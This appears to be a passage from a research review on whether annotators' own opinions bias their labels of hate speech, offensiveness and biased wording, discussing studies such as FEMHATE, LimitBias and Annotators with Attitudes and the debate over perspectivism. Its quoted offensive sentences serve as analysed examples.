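In the incivility experiments, researchers mostly inferred people's opinions from their party or camp. A more direct test is to ask annotators their opinion on the statement or issue they are labelling and check whether their labels depend on it, but researchers have seldom done this. In the clearest case, people with strong opinions were more lenient towards statements they agreed with, but they were judging whether the wording was neutral, not whether it was offensive. The evidence for hate speech is much weaker, because unbiased annotators could also have produced the most relevant finding.

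### Agreement and hatefulness in 400 assertions about women

For *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, Wojatzki and colleagues (2018) created FEMHATE, a dataset of 400 assertions that target women. Women and men judged how hateful the assertions were and said whether they agreed with them. The researchers expected perceived hatefulness to depend substantially on whether the reader belonged to the targeted group and whether the reader agreed with the assertion.

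Wojatzki and colleagues found that women and men judged the extreme cases consistently. They also found that hatefulness and agreement were strongly related, and concluded that a low agreement score is a prerequisite for hate speech.

Calling disagreement a prerequisite means that people judge an assertion hateful only if most of them disagree with it. They can also disagree with an assertion without judging it hateful. Few people would agree that women prefer cold tea to hot tea, for example, but nobody would call that hateful. A graph of agreement against hatefulness would show almost no assertions that are both widely accepted and hateful, while those most people reject would range from harmless to vile.

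Wojatzki and colleagues also used agreement judgements to detect hate speech automatically. Their best system did much better than a support vector machine (a standard classifier) based on short word sequences, so agreement is evidently very useful for predicting hatefulness. A platform would need to use such a system carefully, though, because civil minority opinions also get little agreement.

The prerequisite may depend on whom the researchers ask. On a forum where contempt for women is normal, many members could agree with a vile assertion about women. If they still called it hateful, the prerequisite would fail. If they called it harmless, the prerequisite would hold, but perhaps only because their opinions had determined their labels.

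### The same correlation with and without bias

There is a simple reason to expect hateful assertions to get little agreement, which is that most people reject them for being hateful. That requires no bias. Suppose that 100 people rate three invented assertions about cyclists from 0 (not hateful) to 10 (extremely hateful). The table gives the average ratings from those who agree and those who disagree with each assertion, first for unbiased annotators and then for biased ones:

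| Assertion | Share who agree | Unbiased: agree / disagree | Biased: agree / disagree | Overall average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyclists should use lights at night." | 90% | 1 / 1 | 0.8 / 2.8 | 1 |
| "Cyclists slow everyone else down." | 50% | 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 3 |
| "Cyclists are vermin." | 10% | 9 / 9 | 4.5 / 9.5 | 9 |

The unbiased annotators all give an assertion the same hatefulness rating, whether or not they agree with it. The biased annotators rate an assertion two to five points lower if they agree with it. But the two groups have the same overall averages and the same correlation between agreement and average hatefulness across the three assertions (−0.96), so nobody could use that correlation to tell them apart.

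For own-stance bias to exist, annotators who disagree with an assertion must rate it as more hateful than annotators who agree with it do. The prerequisite that Wojatzki and colleagues describe is a pattern across different assertions, so it could hold whether the bias is large or absent.

Comparing annotators who agree with an assertion to those who disagree with it is hard, because so few people agree with the worst assertions. If one person in ten agrees that cyclists are vermin, a random group of three annotators has only a 27% chance of including both someone who agrees and someone who disagrees, and a group of five has a 41% chance. In a dataset of ordinary size, most such comments therefore won't have annotators on both sides, even if the researchers asked everyone for their opinion.

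Moderately hateful comments are probably more informative than extreme ones. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (2019) analysed 5,665 crowd ratings of 1,133 social media comments, five per comment. Raters agreed most about the least hateful comments and least about the moderately hateful ones. This is broadly consistent with FEMHATE, where women and men judged the extreme cases alike.

However, this pattern partly follows from how averages work. On a scale from 1 to 5, a comment can average 1 only if everyone gives it a 1, but it can average 3 if everyone gives it a 3 or if half the raters give it a 1 and half give it a 5. Comments that divide raters therefore tend to average near the middle of the scale. Comments in that range are a good place to look for own-stance bias, but raters may disagree about them for reasons other than their own opinions.

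### Other reasons for a difference within one assertion

Even if researchers find that people who disagree with an assertion rate it as more hateful, judging it hateful could be what led them to disagree. A driver who is fed up with cyclists might answer "disagree" to "Cyclists are vermin" because they notice its contempt, even though they share the complaint behind it. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that people don't want to call a statement racist if they agree with it, but people may also be reluctant to agree with a statement they have already called racist.

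People may also interpret the same assertion differently. Someone who reads "Cyclists slow everyone else down" as a remark about narrow roads may agree with it and find it harmless, while someone who reads it as contempt for cyclists may disagree and find it offensive. Their labels would then correlate with their opinions because both depend on how they interpreted the sentence.

Asking annotators about the issue instead of the assertion avoids much of this, because whether the driver wants the cycle lane removed doesn't depend on how nasty a particular comment is. But an annotator's opinion on the issue is only a rough guide to what they think of each comment about it.

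Lane opponents might also rate a pro-lane comment more harshly than lane supporters do simply because they are stricter about everything. Researchers can rule this out by having both groups rate comments from both sides. They can then calculate:

bias = ½ × [(opponents' rating of the pro-lane comment − supporters' rating of it) + (supporters' rating of the anti-lane comment − opponents' rating of it)]

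If opponents rate everything two points higher than supporters do, the first difference is 2 and the second is −2, so the bias is zero. If instead everyone adds two points to whatever they disagree with, both differences are 2, and so is the bias. Each difference compares ratings of a single comment, so it doesn't matter if one comment is much nastier than the other.

### Ten topics, with opinions collected last

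Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018) used a design with all of these features in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. They studied how crowd-workers' opinions affect their labels when the workers have strict rules to follow. The task was therefore prescriptive, but the workers were labelling biased wording, not hostility.

Hube and colleagues chose ten controversial topics, including abortion, capital punishment and feminism. For each topic, they wrote or selected a main statement that captured the dispute, such as "Abortion should be legal", and added four opinionated statements, two supporting it and two opposing it. The opinionated statements came from existing collections of subjective sentences from Wikipedia and ideological books.

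The workers' task had two steps:

1. They labelled the opinionated statements as "biased" or "neutral", or answered "I don't know". They had an explanation of both terms, a guideline and several examples of each.
2. They read the main statement for each topic and chose one of five answers from "I strongly agree" to "I strongly disagree".

Hube and colleagues predicted that workers would be more likely to label a statement neutral if they agreed with it. Their example is the statement that an abortion is "the murder of a human baby embryo or fetus". A worker who wants abortion illegal should be more inclined to call this neutral than one who wants it legal.

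Having two statements on each side lets researchers separate own-stance bias from general strictness, which varies with annotators' politics. Hube and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yano, Resnik and Smith, in which conservative workers saw more bias than moderates did at both the liberal and the conservative ends of the spectrum. If the study had used only liberal statements, this would have looked like hostility to liberals.

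The order of the steps also matters. A worker who has just declared support for legal abortion might label the next statements with that position in mind, or guess what the researchers are looking for and try to appear fair. Asking for opinions last prevents this, but workers could then adjust their opinions to fit their labels, or change their minds slightly after reading four arguments about abortion. This seems the smaller risk, because opinions on such familiar controversies are probably fairly stable.

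All four statements in a group are opinionated, so the guideline presumably calls for "biased" in most cases. The design can therefore reveal when workers overlook bias in an ally's statement, as the lane supporter does when excusing a contemptuous comment about drivers, but a worker who labels an opponent's statement "biased" is usually correct. Researchers would have to include neutral statements to find out whether people also see bias in those from the other side, as when someone marks the shopkeeper's polite objection to the cycle lane as hostile.

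### Strong opinions and experienced workers

Hube and colleagues (2019) found that workers were more likely to label a statement neutral if its stance matched their own opinion. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) summarises their main result as showing that workers with strong opinions produce biased annotations. The bias also affected experienced workers, according to Hettiachchi and colleagues (2023) in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) notes that the bias was smaller when workers had to think about how others might answer or were warned about their own possible biases.

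This is the best direct evidence that annotators' own opinions affect labels they are supposed to base on a guideline. The workers had definitions and examples, which makes it better evidence than a survey of what people find rude. Each worker also gave an opinion on the topic in question, which makes it better than a comparison of Democrats with Republicans, since a Democrat who opposes abortion would count as an opponent.

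The result for strong opinions fits Sherif's sorting studies. If researchers group together everyone who leans towards legal abortion, the mild supporters could dilute a large bias among the committed ones.

The result for experienced workers is not very surprising. Crowd-workers gain experience by completing many tasks for many clients, and most of those tasks have nothing to do with abortion or capital punishment. They learn to read instructions and pass quality checks, which does not require them to notice when a sentence seems reasonable only because they believe it. We can infer little from this finding about annotators who have spent weeks applying one definition of hate speech and discussing their mistakes.

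### Is judging neutrality like judging hatefulness?

People may find it especially hard to set their opinions aside when they judge neutrality. In a related task for *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (2018), Hube and Fetahu asked crowd-workers to treat each statement as a fact and to call it biased only if they could think of a more neutral way to put it. They wanted workers to focus on the phrasing and ignore the content. Workers labelled 1,843 of the 4,952 statements in the final dataset as biased.

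People easily treat a statement as fact when they already believe it. A worker who thinks that abortion kills a child may sincerely regard "murder" as the plain word for it and be unable to think of a more neutral one. Someone who doesn't believe this will immediately suggest "termination". Neither worker needs to be lazy or partisan in the ordinary sense, since they disagree about the wording because they disagree about what it describes.

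This problem should be smaller for some hateful comments, such as "Cyclists are vermin". That comment doesn't describe anything a cyclist and a driver could see differently, and even a driver who hates cyclists can recognise it as an insult. A study of neutrality probably overstates the effect of annotators' opinions on how they label such comments.

But a lot of contempt takes the form of a factual claim. People may regard the statement that women are worse at science as an ordinary observation if they believe it and as a slur if they don't. For such claims, the neutrality results seem a better guide. If so, own-stance bias in hate speech labels should be larger for demeaning generalisations than for name-calling. FEMHATE would be a suitable dataset for testing this because it consists of assertions about women that people can agree or disagree with.

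### Search results about zoos and social networks

Annotators' opinions may also affect what position they think a text takes. This judgement comes before any judgement about hostility, since an annotator can't mark a comment as hostile for opposing her view unless she thinks it does.

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, using web search results on debated questions, such as whether zoos should exist. Crowd-workers saw each result's title, snippet and link, and rated its stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly opposing" to "strongly supporting". They also rated their own stance on the same kind of scale. The researchers feared that workers would read their own attitudes into the results, especially the ambiguous ones.

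After a pilot study on two topics, they changed the task and collected the final data on nine:

| | Pilot study | Final data |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Zoos, social networks | Those two and seven others, such as school uniforms |
| Search results | 643, some of them ambiguous | 480, all clearly opinionated |
| Workers | 109 in the United States | 56 in several countries, with stricter entry requirements |
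| Labels | 1,994 | 1,499 |
| Inter-annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Correlation between a worker's own stance and their average label | 0.27 | −0.07 |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but can handle texts with different numbers of annotators. The pilot correlation of 0.27 was statistically significant, and workers' own stances accounted for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in their average labels.

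The correlation was positive, meaning that workers who favoured zoos rated the search results as more favourable to zoos than workers who opposed zoos did. Contrast and the hostile media effect would both produce a negative correlation. The pilot workers seem instead to have interpreted the results as closer to their own position, which is assimilation. Perhaps this is because search results about zoos are mostly mild and the workers did not care much about zoos.

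This result therefore doesn't imply that annotators label opposing views as more hostile. If annotators read an ambiguous comment as agreeing with them, they have less reason to find it hostile, so they would be too lenient towards unclear comments from opponents.

The pilot correlation may also not come from workers' opinions influencing their labels. Draws and colleagues report a single correlation for workers across both topics. Suppose that people like zoos more than social networks, and that the search results about zoos are also more favourable. Workers labelling the zoo results would then have more positive opinions and give more positive labels, so the correlation would be positive even if every label were correct. The across-assertion correlation in FEMHATE has the same weakness.

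Alternatively, some people may prefer the upper end of any scale. They would report strong support for zoos and also rate the pages as supportive. Another result from the pilot makes both explanations more plausible. Each worker's first label correlated at 0.31 with the average of their remaining labels. Draws and colleagues suspected anchoring, in which the first judgement serves as a reference point for the rest. But a worker who tends to tick high numbers, or whose topic has more favourable results, would also give a high first label and high labels afterwards.

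### Did clearer texts remove the effect?

In the final data, both correlations were close to zero. Clear texts and better workers may eliminate the influence of opinions, but these correlations alone don't establish this. In the pilot, workers mostly agreed about pages with an obvious position, such as "Why Zoos Are An Important Part Of Responsible Wildlife", and disagreed about pages such as "Are Zoos Good Or Bad For Animals/Wildlife?". Draws and colleagues suspected that ambiguous items were the main source of the bias.

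This result is more relevant to ambiguity than Liang and Zhang's, because Draws and colleagues changed the texts. But they also changed the topics, the workers' qualifications and the countries, any of which could have made the difference. For instance, a worker in Germany may have a weaker opinion on school uniforms than an American has on social networks.

The final sample was also small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.07 among 56 workers is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.33 and 0.20, and the difference between the pilot and final correlations is only just statistically significant. Draws and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The final data were 2.3 times as likely without a correlation as with one, which is weak evidence of no effect. The pilot data were about 12 times as likely with a correlation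 as without one.

Even if selecting clear texts works, people who label hateful comments can't rely on it. Draws and colleagues could discard ambiguous search results because they needed a set of pages with known positions. A platform has to deal with whatever its users write, including sarcasm and insinuation. A classifier trained only on obvious cases will have cleaner labels but no examples of the comments that are hardest to judge.

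### Why existing datasets rarely settle the question

Of these studies, only FEMHATE asked people to judge hatefulness. Hube and colleagues studied judgements of neutral wording, and Draws and colleagues studied judgements of the positions taken by web pages in search results. Applying their results to hate speech assumes that opinions affect all these judgements in similar ways, which is plausible for neutral wording but doubtful for the positions of web pages.

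Researchers could test for the bias in other datasets if these recorded annotators' opinions, but very few of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed record even political leanings.

Crowdsourcing research has a similar gap. Draws and colleagues examined 27 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at a leading conference in the field. Three experts judged which biases could have affected each labelling task. At least two of the three thought confirmation bias could have affected 16 of the tasks, and the affect heuristic 15. The affect heuristic, which is close to what the previous section called substitution, means that workers might be swayed by how much they liked an item. Only eight of the 27 papers discussed any such bias, even partly. The experts judged only whether a bias was possible, so these figures don't show how often it occurred.

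For tasks where workers' liking for an item might affect how they label it, Draws and colleagues recommend asking workers how favourably they view each item and checking whether their answers predict their labels. For hateful comments, it would be better to ask workers for their opinion on the issue than for a rating of the comment, since they may dislike a comment because it is hateful.

Researchers could test this by having both Trump and Biden supporters relabel the election tweets from Grimminger and Klinger's study, then asking each annotator which candidate they preferred. They should analyse the civil and hateful tweets separately, because an annotator who excuses hateful tweets from allies won't necessarily label opponents' civil tweets as hateful.

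## Do politics and moral beliefs shift labels, and is every shift an error?

Researchers more often measure annotators' broader beliefs than their opinions on the issue itself. They check whether political leaning, prejudice or moral values, for example, predict the labels. This gives only indirect evidence of own-stance bias. Suppose the newspaper asked its annotators how they vote instead of whether they want the cycle lane. If Green voters marked fewer insults against drivers as hostile, the reason might be their support for the lane, or they might be more relaxed about rude language in general. If voters of every party gave the same labels on average, own-stance bias could still exist, because some Green voters might oppose this particular lane.

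An annotator's general belief is more informative when it closely matches what the comments say and when researchers also include comments whose labels it shouldn't affect.

### Racist beliefs and anti-Black posts

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this kind, comes close to meeting both conditions. In it, 641 American crowd-workers rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a variety of English common among Black Americans) and five contained swearwords. The workers then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards racial minorities.

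The table gives the correlations between workers' beliefs and their average ratings. "None" means that the correlation was not significant.

| Posts | Racist beliefs: rated offensive / racist | Conservatism: rated offensive / racist |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | −0.51 / −0.57 | −0.37 / −0.44 |
| African American English | None / 0.09 | None / 0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearing | None / None | 0.17 / None |

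Workers' racist beliefs accounted for about a third (0.57 squared) of the variation in their ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were. This is nearly a test of own-stance bias, because several of those posts express the beliefs that the scale measures. One reads "Where is white history month?" and another reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Workers who scored high on the scale probably agreed with both.

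Workers with racist beliefs gave lower ratings only to the anti-Black posts, so general leniency doesn't explain the result. Workers who were more tolerant of everything would have given all three kinds of post lower ratings. Those with racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as very slightly more racist, although these posts were about things like trainers and friendship and contained no position on race for a worker to oppose. Sap and colleagues suggest that workers associated the dialect with Black people, and that some people consider any mention of race racist. If so, the workers were reacting to the commenter's group rather than their stance.

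The study suggests that people excuse posts they agree with. It can't show whether they also see hostility in posts they disagree with, because it has no civil posts that workers with racist beliefs would oppose, such as a polite argument for reparations for slavery.

In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six workers per post. Workers with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but conservatism no longer had a significant effect on these ratings. Politics therefore seems to predict these ratings less well than beliefs about the subject of the posts. However, the researchers measured each attitude with a single question this time, which would weaken any correlation.

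Sap and colleagues gave no definition of offensive or racist because they wanted to know how people perceived the posts. Their task was descriptive, so a sincere low rating was not label noise. The study can't show how the same workers would have labelled the posts if given a definition.

### When right-leaning workers marked more tweets as hateful

Hettiachchi and colleagues did give workers instructions and compared their labels with experts' labels. They collected 140 tweets aimed at seven public figures, including authors, journalists and activists. Two of the researchers labelled the tweets for misogynistic or sexist hate speech, and a third, an expert in discrimination and media law, made the final decisions. They judged 50 tweets hateful.

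Each of 109 American crowd-workers labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not. They then sorted 15 others into five kinds of hate speech, such as threats or sexualised abuse, or "not hate speech". In the first round, left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70% of tweets and right-leaning workers on 63%. The gap was wider in the second round, at 69% and 54%, counting any kind of hate speech as a match.

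It would be easy to conclude that right-leaning workers overlooked misogyny because they sympathised with it. But they marked more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers did, 42% against 29% in the first round and 68% against 45% in the second. If both groups saw the same mix of tweets, these averages imply roughly the following:

| | Left-leaning workers | Right-leaning workers |
|---|---|---|
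| First round: hateful tweets caught | 49% | 56% |
| First round: other tweets marked as hate speech | 17% | 33% |
| Second round: hateful tweets caught | 70% | 81% |
| Second round: other tweets marked as hate speech | 32% | 61% |

Right-leaning workers apparently caught slightly more of the hateful tweets but scored worse because they wrongly labelled more of the other tweets as hateful. Someone who labelled every tweet "not hate speech" would have matched the experts 64% of the time, more often than right-leaning workers did in either round.

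Workers' attitudes to women don't fit simple own-stance bias either. Hostile sexism correlated only weakly (0.13) with the share of tweets a worker marked as hate speech. Benevolent sexism, the belief that women have special feminine qualities and need protection, correlated more strongly (0.48). A man who thinks women need protection may regard any rude tweet to a woman as hateful, whether or not he agrees with its point.

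Carelessness could explain part of this pattern. Five of the six options in the second round were kinds of hate speech, so a worker who clicked at random would have marked 83% of tweets as hateful. The workers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.15), which suggests that many labels were close to guesses. However, Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded nine workers who failed an attention check.

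The study also found that workers who cared more about acting on their moral principles matched the experts less often (a correlation of −0.61). It argues that accurate labelling requires people to suppress their own values. But these workers also marked more tweets as hate speech, so they may have preferred flagging a harmless tweet to missing a hateful one.

Interviews with nine other workers give more direct evidence about personal values. One said that the people who set the tasks "are not looking for my opinion". Another sometimes put personal values above the instructions and thought it worth the trouble this caused. A third said that, depending on their mood that day, they might resent how sensitive the world is and choose "not hate speech". At least some annotators, then, know that their own views affect their labels. They aren't confusing stance with attitude, so explaining the difference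 more clearly wouldn't necessarily change how they label.

All the accuracy figures depend on the labels of experts, whose politics the study does not report. If the experts leaned left, that might partly explain why left-leaning workers' labels matched theirs. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that the expert labels are not the same as the truth.

### Authoritarianism, dominance and sexism

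A study of sexist texts also found that beliefs usually associated with the right can have opposite effects. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 crowd-workers in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 texts from two existing datasets, following parts of the original guidelines. The workers answered three questionnaires:

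- **Right-wing authoritarianism** is an attachment to tradition and cultural conservatism.
- **Social dominance orientation** is approval of hierarchies in which some groups rank above others.
- **Hostile neosexism** includes opposition to policies that improve women's position and the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage.

Workers who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely than moderate scorers to call a text sexist, while those who scored high on social dominance or neosexism were less likely to. The estimated effects are large but very imprecise. If a moderate scorer has a 50% chance of calling a text sexist, the regression implies a 93% chance for an otherwise identical worker with high authoritarianism, 15% for one with high social dominance and 18% for one with high neosexism. The 95% confidence interval for the 93% figure runs from about 67% to 99%.

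Own-stance bias would produce the neosexism result, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, because someone who resents feminism is more likely to agree with a sexist text and so to excuse it. They attribute the authoritarianism result to benevolent sexism, which would fit the crowd-workers who labelled the misogynistic tweets.

However, these results are tentative. Workers with very high authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from moderate ones, which is odd if authoritarianism makes people stricter. An earlier pilot study by the same group found no link between attitudes and labels. The workers agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance, with an alpha of 0.02. Their majority labels matched the original ones for 71% of texts, although labelling every text "not sexist" would have matched 78%. With so few workers and such noisy labels, a few people with unusual labelling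 habits could have produced the differences.

The regression also combines all the texts, so it shows who used the label "sexist" more often but not which texts they used it for. A worker with neosexist beliefs might excuse only the texts they agree with, or might rarely call anything sexist. Distinguishing these possibilities would require including texts that such a worker opposes, such as feminists' contemptuous remarks about men.

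Conservatives in Sap and colleagues' first study were more lenient towards anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing, so knowing that an annotator is conservative doesn't tell us which way their labels will shift. Moral values may explain part of this. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found that concerns about care and purity partly accounted for differences between cultures in what people find offensive. Someone who values purity may be disgusted by an obscene comment even if they agree with it, so their label would shift because of their disgust rather than their stance.

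### Moral beliefs and comments about celebrities

If moral beliefs shift labels in different directions on different topics, the shifts can cancel out in an average. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) found a clear example in YouTube comments about six celebrities whom the public had condemned, five for their behaviour and one for being cast in a film. The 57 annotators, who were students, activists and researchers, watched a news video about each controversy and then labelled 210 comments each. For every comment, they judged whether it attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, and rated how unacceptable they found it from 1 to 4.

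Asking separately about the commenter's stance and the comment's acceptability showed that annotators often agreed about which side a comment took but disagreed about how bad it was. Agreement (alpha) was 0.50 for stance but only 0.22 for acceptability.

Lo and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort the annotators into two moral profiles. The 16 people in the smaller group cared more about loyalty, authority and purity than the other 41 did. Both groups gave the comments an average unacceptability of 2.03, but they differed over particular celebrities:

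| Comments about | Loyalty, authority and purity group minus the others | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Kanye West | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Lizzo | −0.13 | +0.08 |
| Halle Bailey | +0.13 | +0.24 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Andrew Tate | −0.12 | −0.04 |

They conclude that moral profile explains disagreement about particular celebrities better than gender or the type of annotator. These averages don't strongly support that, since the typical difference is about 0.12 points for both moral profile and gender. Women were a little stricter than men about almost everyone, while the two moral groups were each stricter about different people, so comparing only overall averages would reveal the gender difference but miss the moral one.

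Own-stance bias could produce this pattern, because an annotator would be strict about attacks on celebrities they support and lenient about attacks on those they dislike. But nobody asked the annotators whether they supported Rowling or Tate. The moral groups also differed over what the comments meant. The smaller group thought that 21% of the comments about Rowling attacked her, while the larger group thought 13% did. Some of the difference may be because annotators received different sets of comments. One group also had only 16 people, so two or three strict annotators could have shifted its average.

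Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, show that combining comments can cancel out differences between groups, and that this is a general problem. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, combining the two comments makes each group look divided among themselves and hides the disagreement between men and women. The study measured polarisation, the extent to which a comment's ratings form separate clusters instead of one. In four datasets, gender and race consistently helped to explain polarisation, and differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators.

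Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also analysed the posts from Sap and colleagues' second study. For some posts, no grouping of the annotators could remove the polarisation. They suspect the small number of ratings per post caused this, since the problem disappeared in datasets with 70 or more ratings per post. They estimate that researchers need up to 20 annotators per comment to attribute polarisation reliably. Six annotators are therefore too few to attribute the disagreement over any one post to their beliefs, even if those beliefs clearly matter across many posts.

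### Should researchers treat different labels as valid perspectives?

None of this settles whether the shifted labels are wrong. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how researchers have moved away from assuming that each text has one correct label. Perspectivists want to keep annotators' differing opinions instead of reducing them to a majority vote. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which means collecting and analysing individual labels, from strong perspectivism, which means also using them to train and test classifiers.

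The best argument for perspectivism is that a majority can overrule the people a comment is about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares annotators from targeted groups with outsiders. It distinguishes "missed harm", where outsiders overlook something the group finds harmful, from "amplified harm", where they object to something the group finds harmless. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Asking outsiders to be stricter would therefore correct some labels and make others worse.

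Members of a group also disagree with one another, so one Black annotator can't speak for all Black readers. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) is about slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. It argues that comparing insiders with outsiders is too simple because it misses the variety of views within a community.

Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating all these views as equally valid, because a racist's opinion on racism would then be as valid as anyone else's. They treat only offence as a matter of individual reaction. Whether a comment is hateful, in their view, depends on the stereotypes that exist in a particular society at a particular time, which researchers can document. An annotator may accurately report that a sexist stereotype doesn't offend them, but they are mistaken if they say the stereotype isn't there.

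The majority may still be wrong. Cercas Curry and colleagues believe that people who have experienced a form of discrimination are better at recognising it, and that guidelines cannot fully make up for not having that experience. They cite a 2021 study by Larimore and others in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. If one woman in a group of five annotators notices a sexist stereotype that the rest miss, Cercas Curry and colleagues would want researchers to take her label seriously. A perspectivist would too, but as a legitimate point of view rather than as evidence of what the comment contains.

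Cercas Curry and colleagues differ more sharply from strong perspectivists over the crowd-worker with racist beliefs who labels an anti-Black post inoffensive. They consider this label an error, whereas a strong perspectivist needs some further reason to leave it out of the training data.

Their position is more convincing for familiar stereotypes than for borderline ones. They concede that the boundaries of hate are fuzzy and that researchers need to work them out with the communities concerned, which leaves open whose judgement prevails when those communities disagree. They recommend asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, but this question would also need refining, because "It's a myth that women can't do maths" refers to a stereotype in order to reject it. Annotators would have to judge whether the commenter endorses the stereotype, and they might judge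 people on their own side more generously.

Much of the dispute matters less if researchers ask about hate and offence separately, as Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend. A moderator could then remove a comment because it is hateful, and use the offence ratings to decide whom to warn about it. Researchers can also keep every individual label without assuming each one is correct. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which is about how annotators interpret the connections between sentences, notes that labels can vary because of misinterpretation as well as valid differences in perspective.

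*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement about whether AI outputs are safe into three kinds, which also suit disagreement about comments. Annotators may misunderstand the task or fail to carry it out, which calls for training and quality control. The policy may be ambiguous and need clarifying. Or annotators may hold different values, in which case the people in charge have to discuss how to accommodate them.

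The annotator who opposes the lane and marks the civil comment A as hostile has not done the task the newspaper set. But if two annotators apply the definition carefully and disagree about whether "typical cyclist" is contemptuous, it would be premature to call either of them biased. Oesterling and colleagues point out that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means making a moral choice.

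### What if the view itself is hateful?

Someone can want a cycle lane removed without despising cyclists, but some views can't be separated from an attitude towards a group. "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote" denies women equal standing however politely someone puts it. One of the posts that Sap and colleagues used reads, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". It contains no insult or swearword, but the view it expresses is itself an attitude towards Black people.

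Annotators who labelled such comments by tone would miss them. The instruction to set stance aside should therefore apply only to the annotator's own stance. They still need to consider the commenter's stance, because what the commenter wants for a group may show how the commenter regards it. These invented comments show how much this varies:

| Comment | Could someone say this and still regard the group as equals? | Who is likely to mislabel it? |
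|---|---|---|
| "Take out the cycle lane." | Yes | People who want the lane, by calling it hostile |
| "Cut immigration by half." | Yes, though some people want this out of contempt | Mainly opponents, by assuming contempt |
| "Women are too gentle for politics." | Disputed, because it sounds like praise but would exclude women | People who share the view, by missing the stereotype |
| "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote." | No | People who share the view, by calling it legitimate opinion |

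An annotator who labels whatever they oppose as hateful will label the last comment correctly if they oppose it, so own-stance bias causes mistakes only among those who agree with the comment. Most of the anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' first study are closer to this comment than to the first one, so the gap between workers with and without racist beliefs may consist almost entirely of racism that the former missed. The gap doesn't show that the other workers exaggerate hostility, or that they judge civil disagreement fairly, because they could have labelled these posts correctly just by marking whatever they disagreed with as hateful.

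The middle two comments are harder, and someone has to decide how the definition treats them. Cercas Curry and colleagues would count the third as sexist, as an example of what they call a benevolent "ism". The people who write definitions also have political opinions, and a broad definition can build those opinions into the task, as the guideline that counted "deportation rhetoric" as hostility might have done. Bias can also return if annotators decide for themselves which views deny a group's equality. In an argument about abortion, for instance, one side may say that a ban denies women's equality, while the other says that abortion denies the equality of the unborn.

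One possible safeguard is to have annotators name the right or status that a comment would deny to a group, then ask whether someone who shares the view would accept that description. A person who thinks women shouldn't vote would have to admit that this takes away a right, even if they consider it justified. Someone who wants less immigration would usually deny thinking that immigrants are inferior. The test can fail because people who feel contempt often deny it. But it works for the post about Black doctors, whose writer calls the view a preference while admitting to judging doctors by their race.

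A platform could instead list the views it counts as hateful, such as support for racial segregation. Annotators would then have less to decide for themselves, but someone would have to update the list as attitudes change. In 1968, LaFave and Sherif classed as moderate a man who would share a restaurant with Black people but not a table. Many annotators today would probably call his view racist.

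## Which instructions help annotators set their own view aside?

Even when a newspaper or platform defines hateful comments carefully, its annotators have to apply the definition to comments they agree or disagree with. Their instructions might be a definition, a long set of rules, a series of separate questions or a single sentence telling them to ignore their opinions.

Researchers who compare instructions usually measure inter-annotator agreement, which can change when own-stance bias doesn't, and can even fall when that bias falls. For example, two lane supporters who both mark whatever they disagree with as hostile have a kappa of 1. If better instructions led one of them to judge the commenter's attitude instead, they would agree on only two of the four example comments and their kappa would fall to 0, even though the labels had improved.

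### Asking annotators to ignore their opinions

Leonardelli and colleagues used the simplest kind of instruction. They told crowd-workers labelling tweets on divisive topics to judge offensiveness "independently from your opinion but solely based on the abusive content". For tweets about the election, they replaced "opinion" with "political orientation".

Every worker received this request, so its effect on the labels is unknown. Even with it, all five workers agreed on only about 43% of the tweets and split three to two on 28%, although Leonardelli and colleagues had deliberately included many tweets that seemed hard to classify. They suspected that workers' opinions had still affected some labels.

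The wording of the instructions may have made the request harder to follow, because the question just before it is "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?" A Trump supporter offended by mild criticism of Trump should answer yes to that question, but no if they follow the request. Asking whether the tweet contains abusive language would have avoided this conflict.

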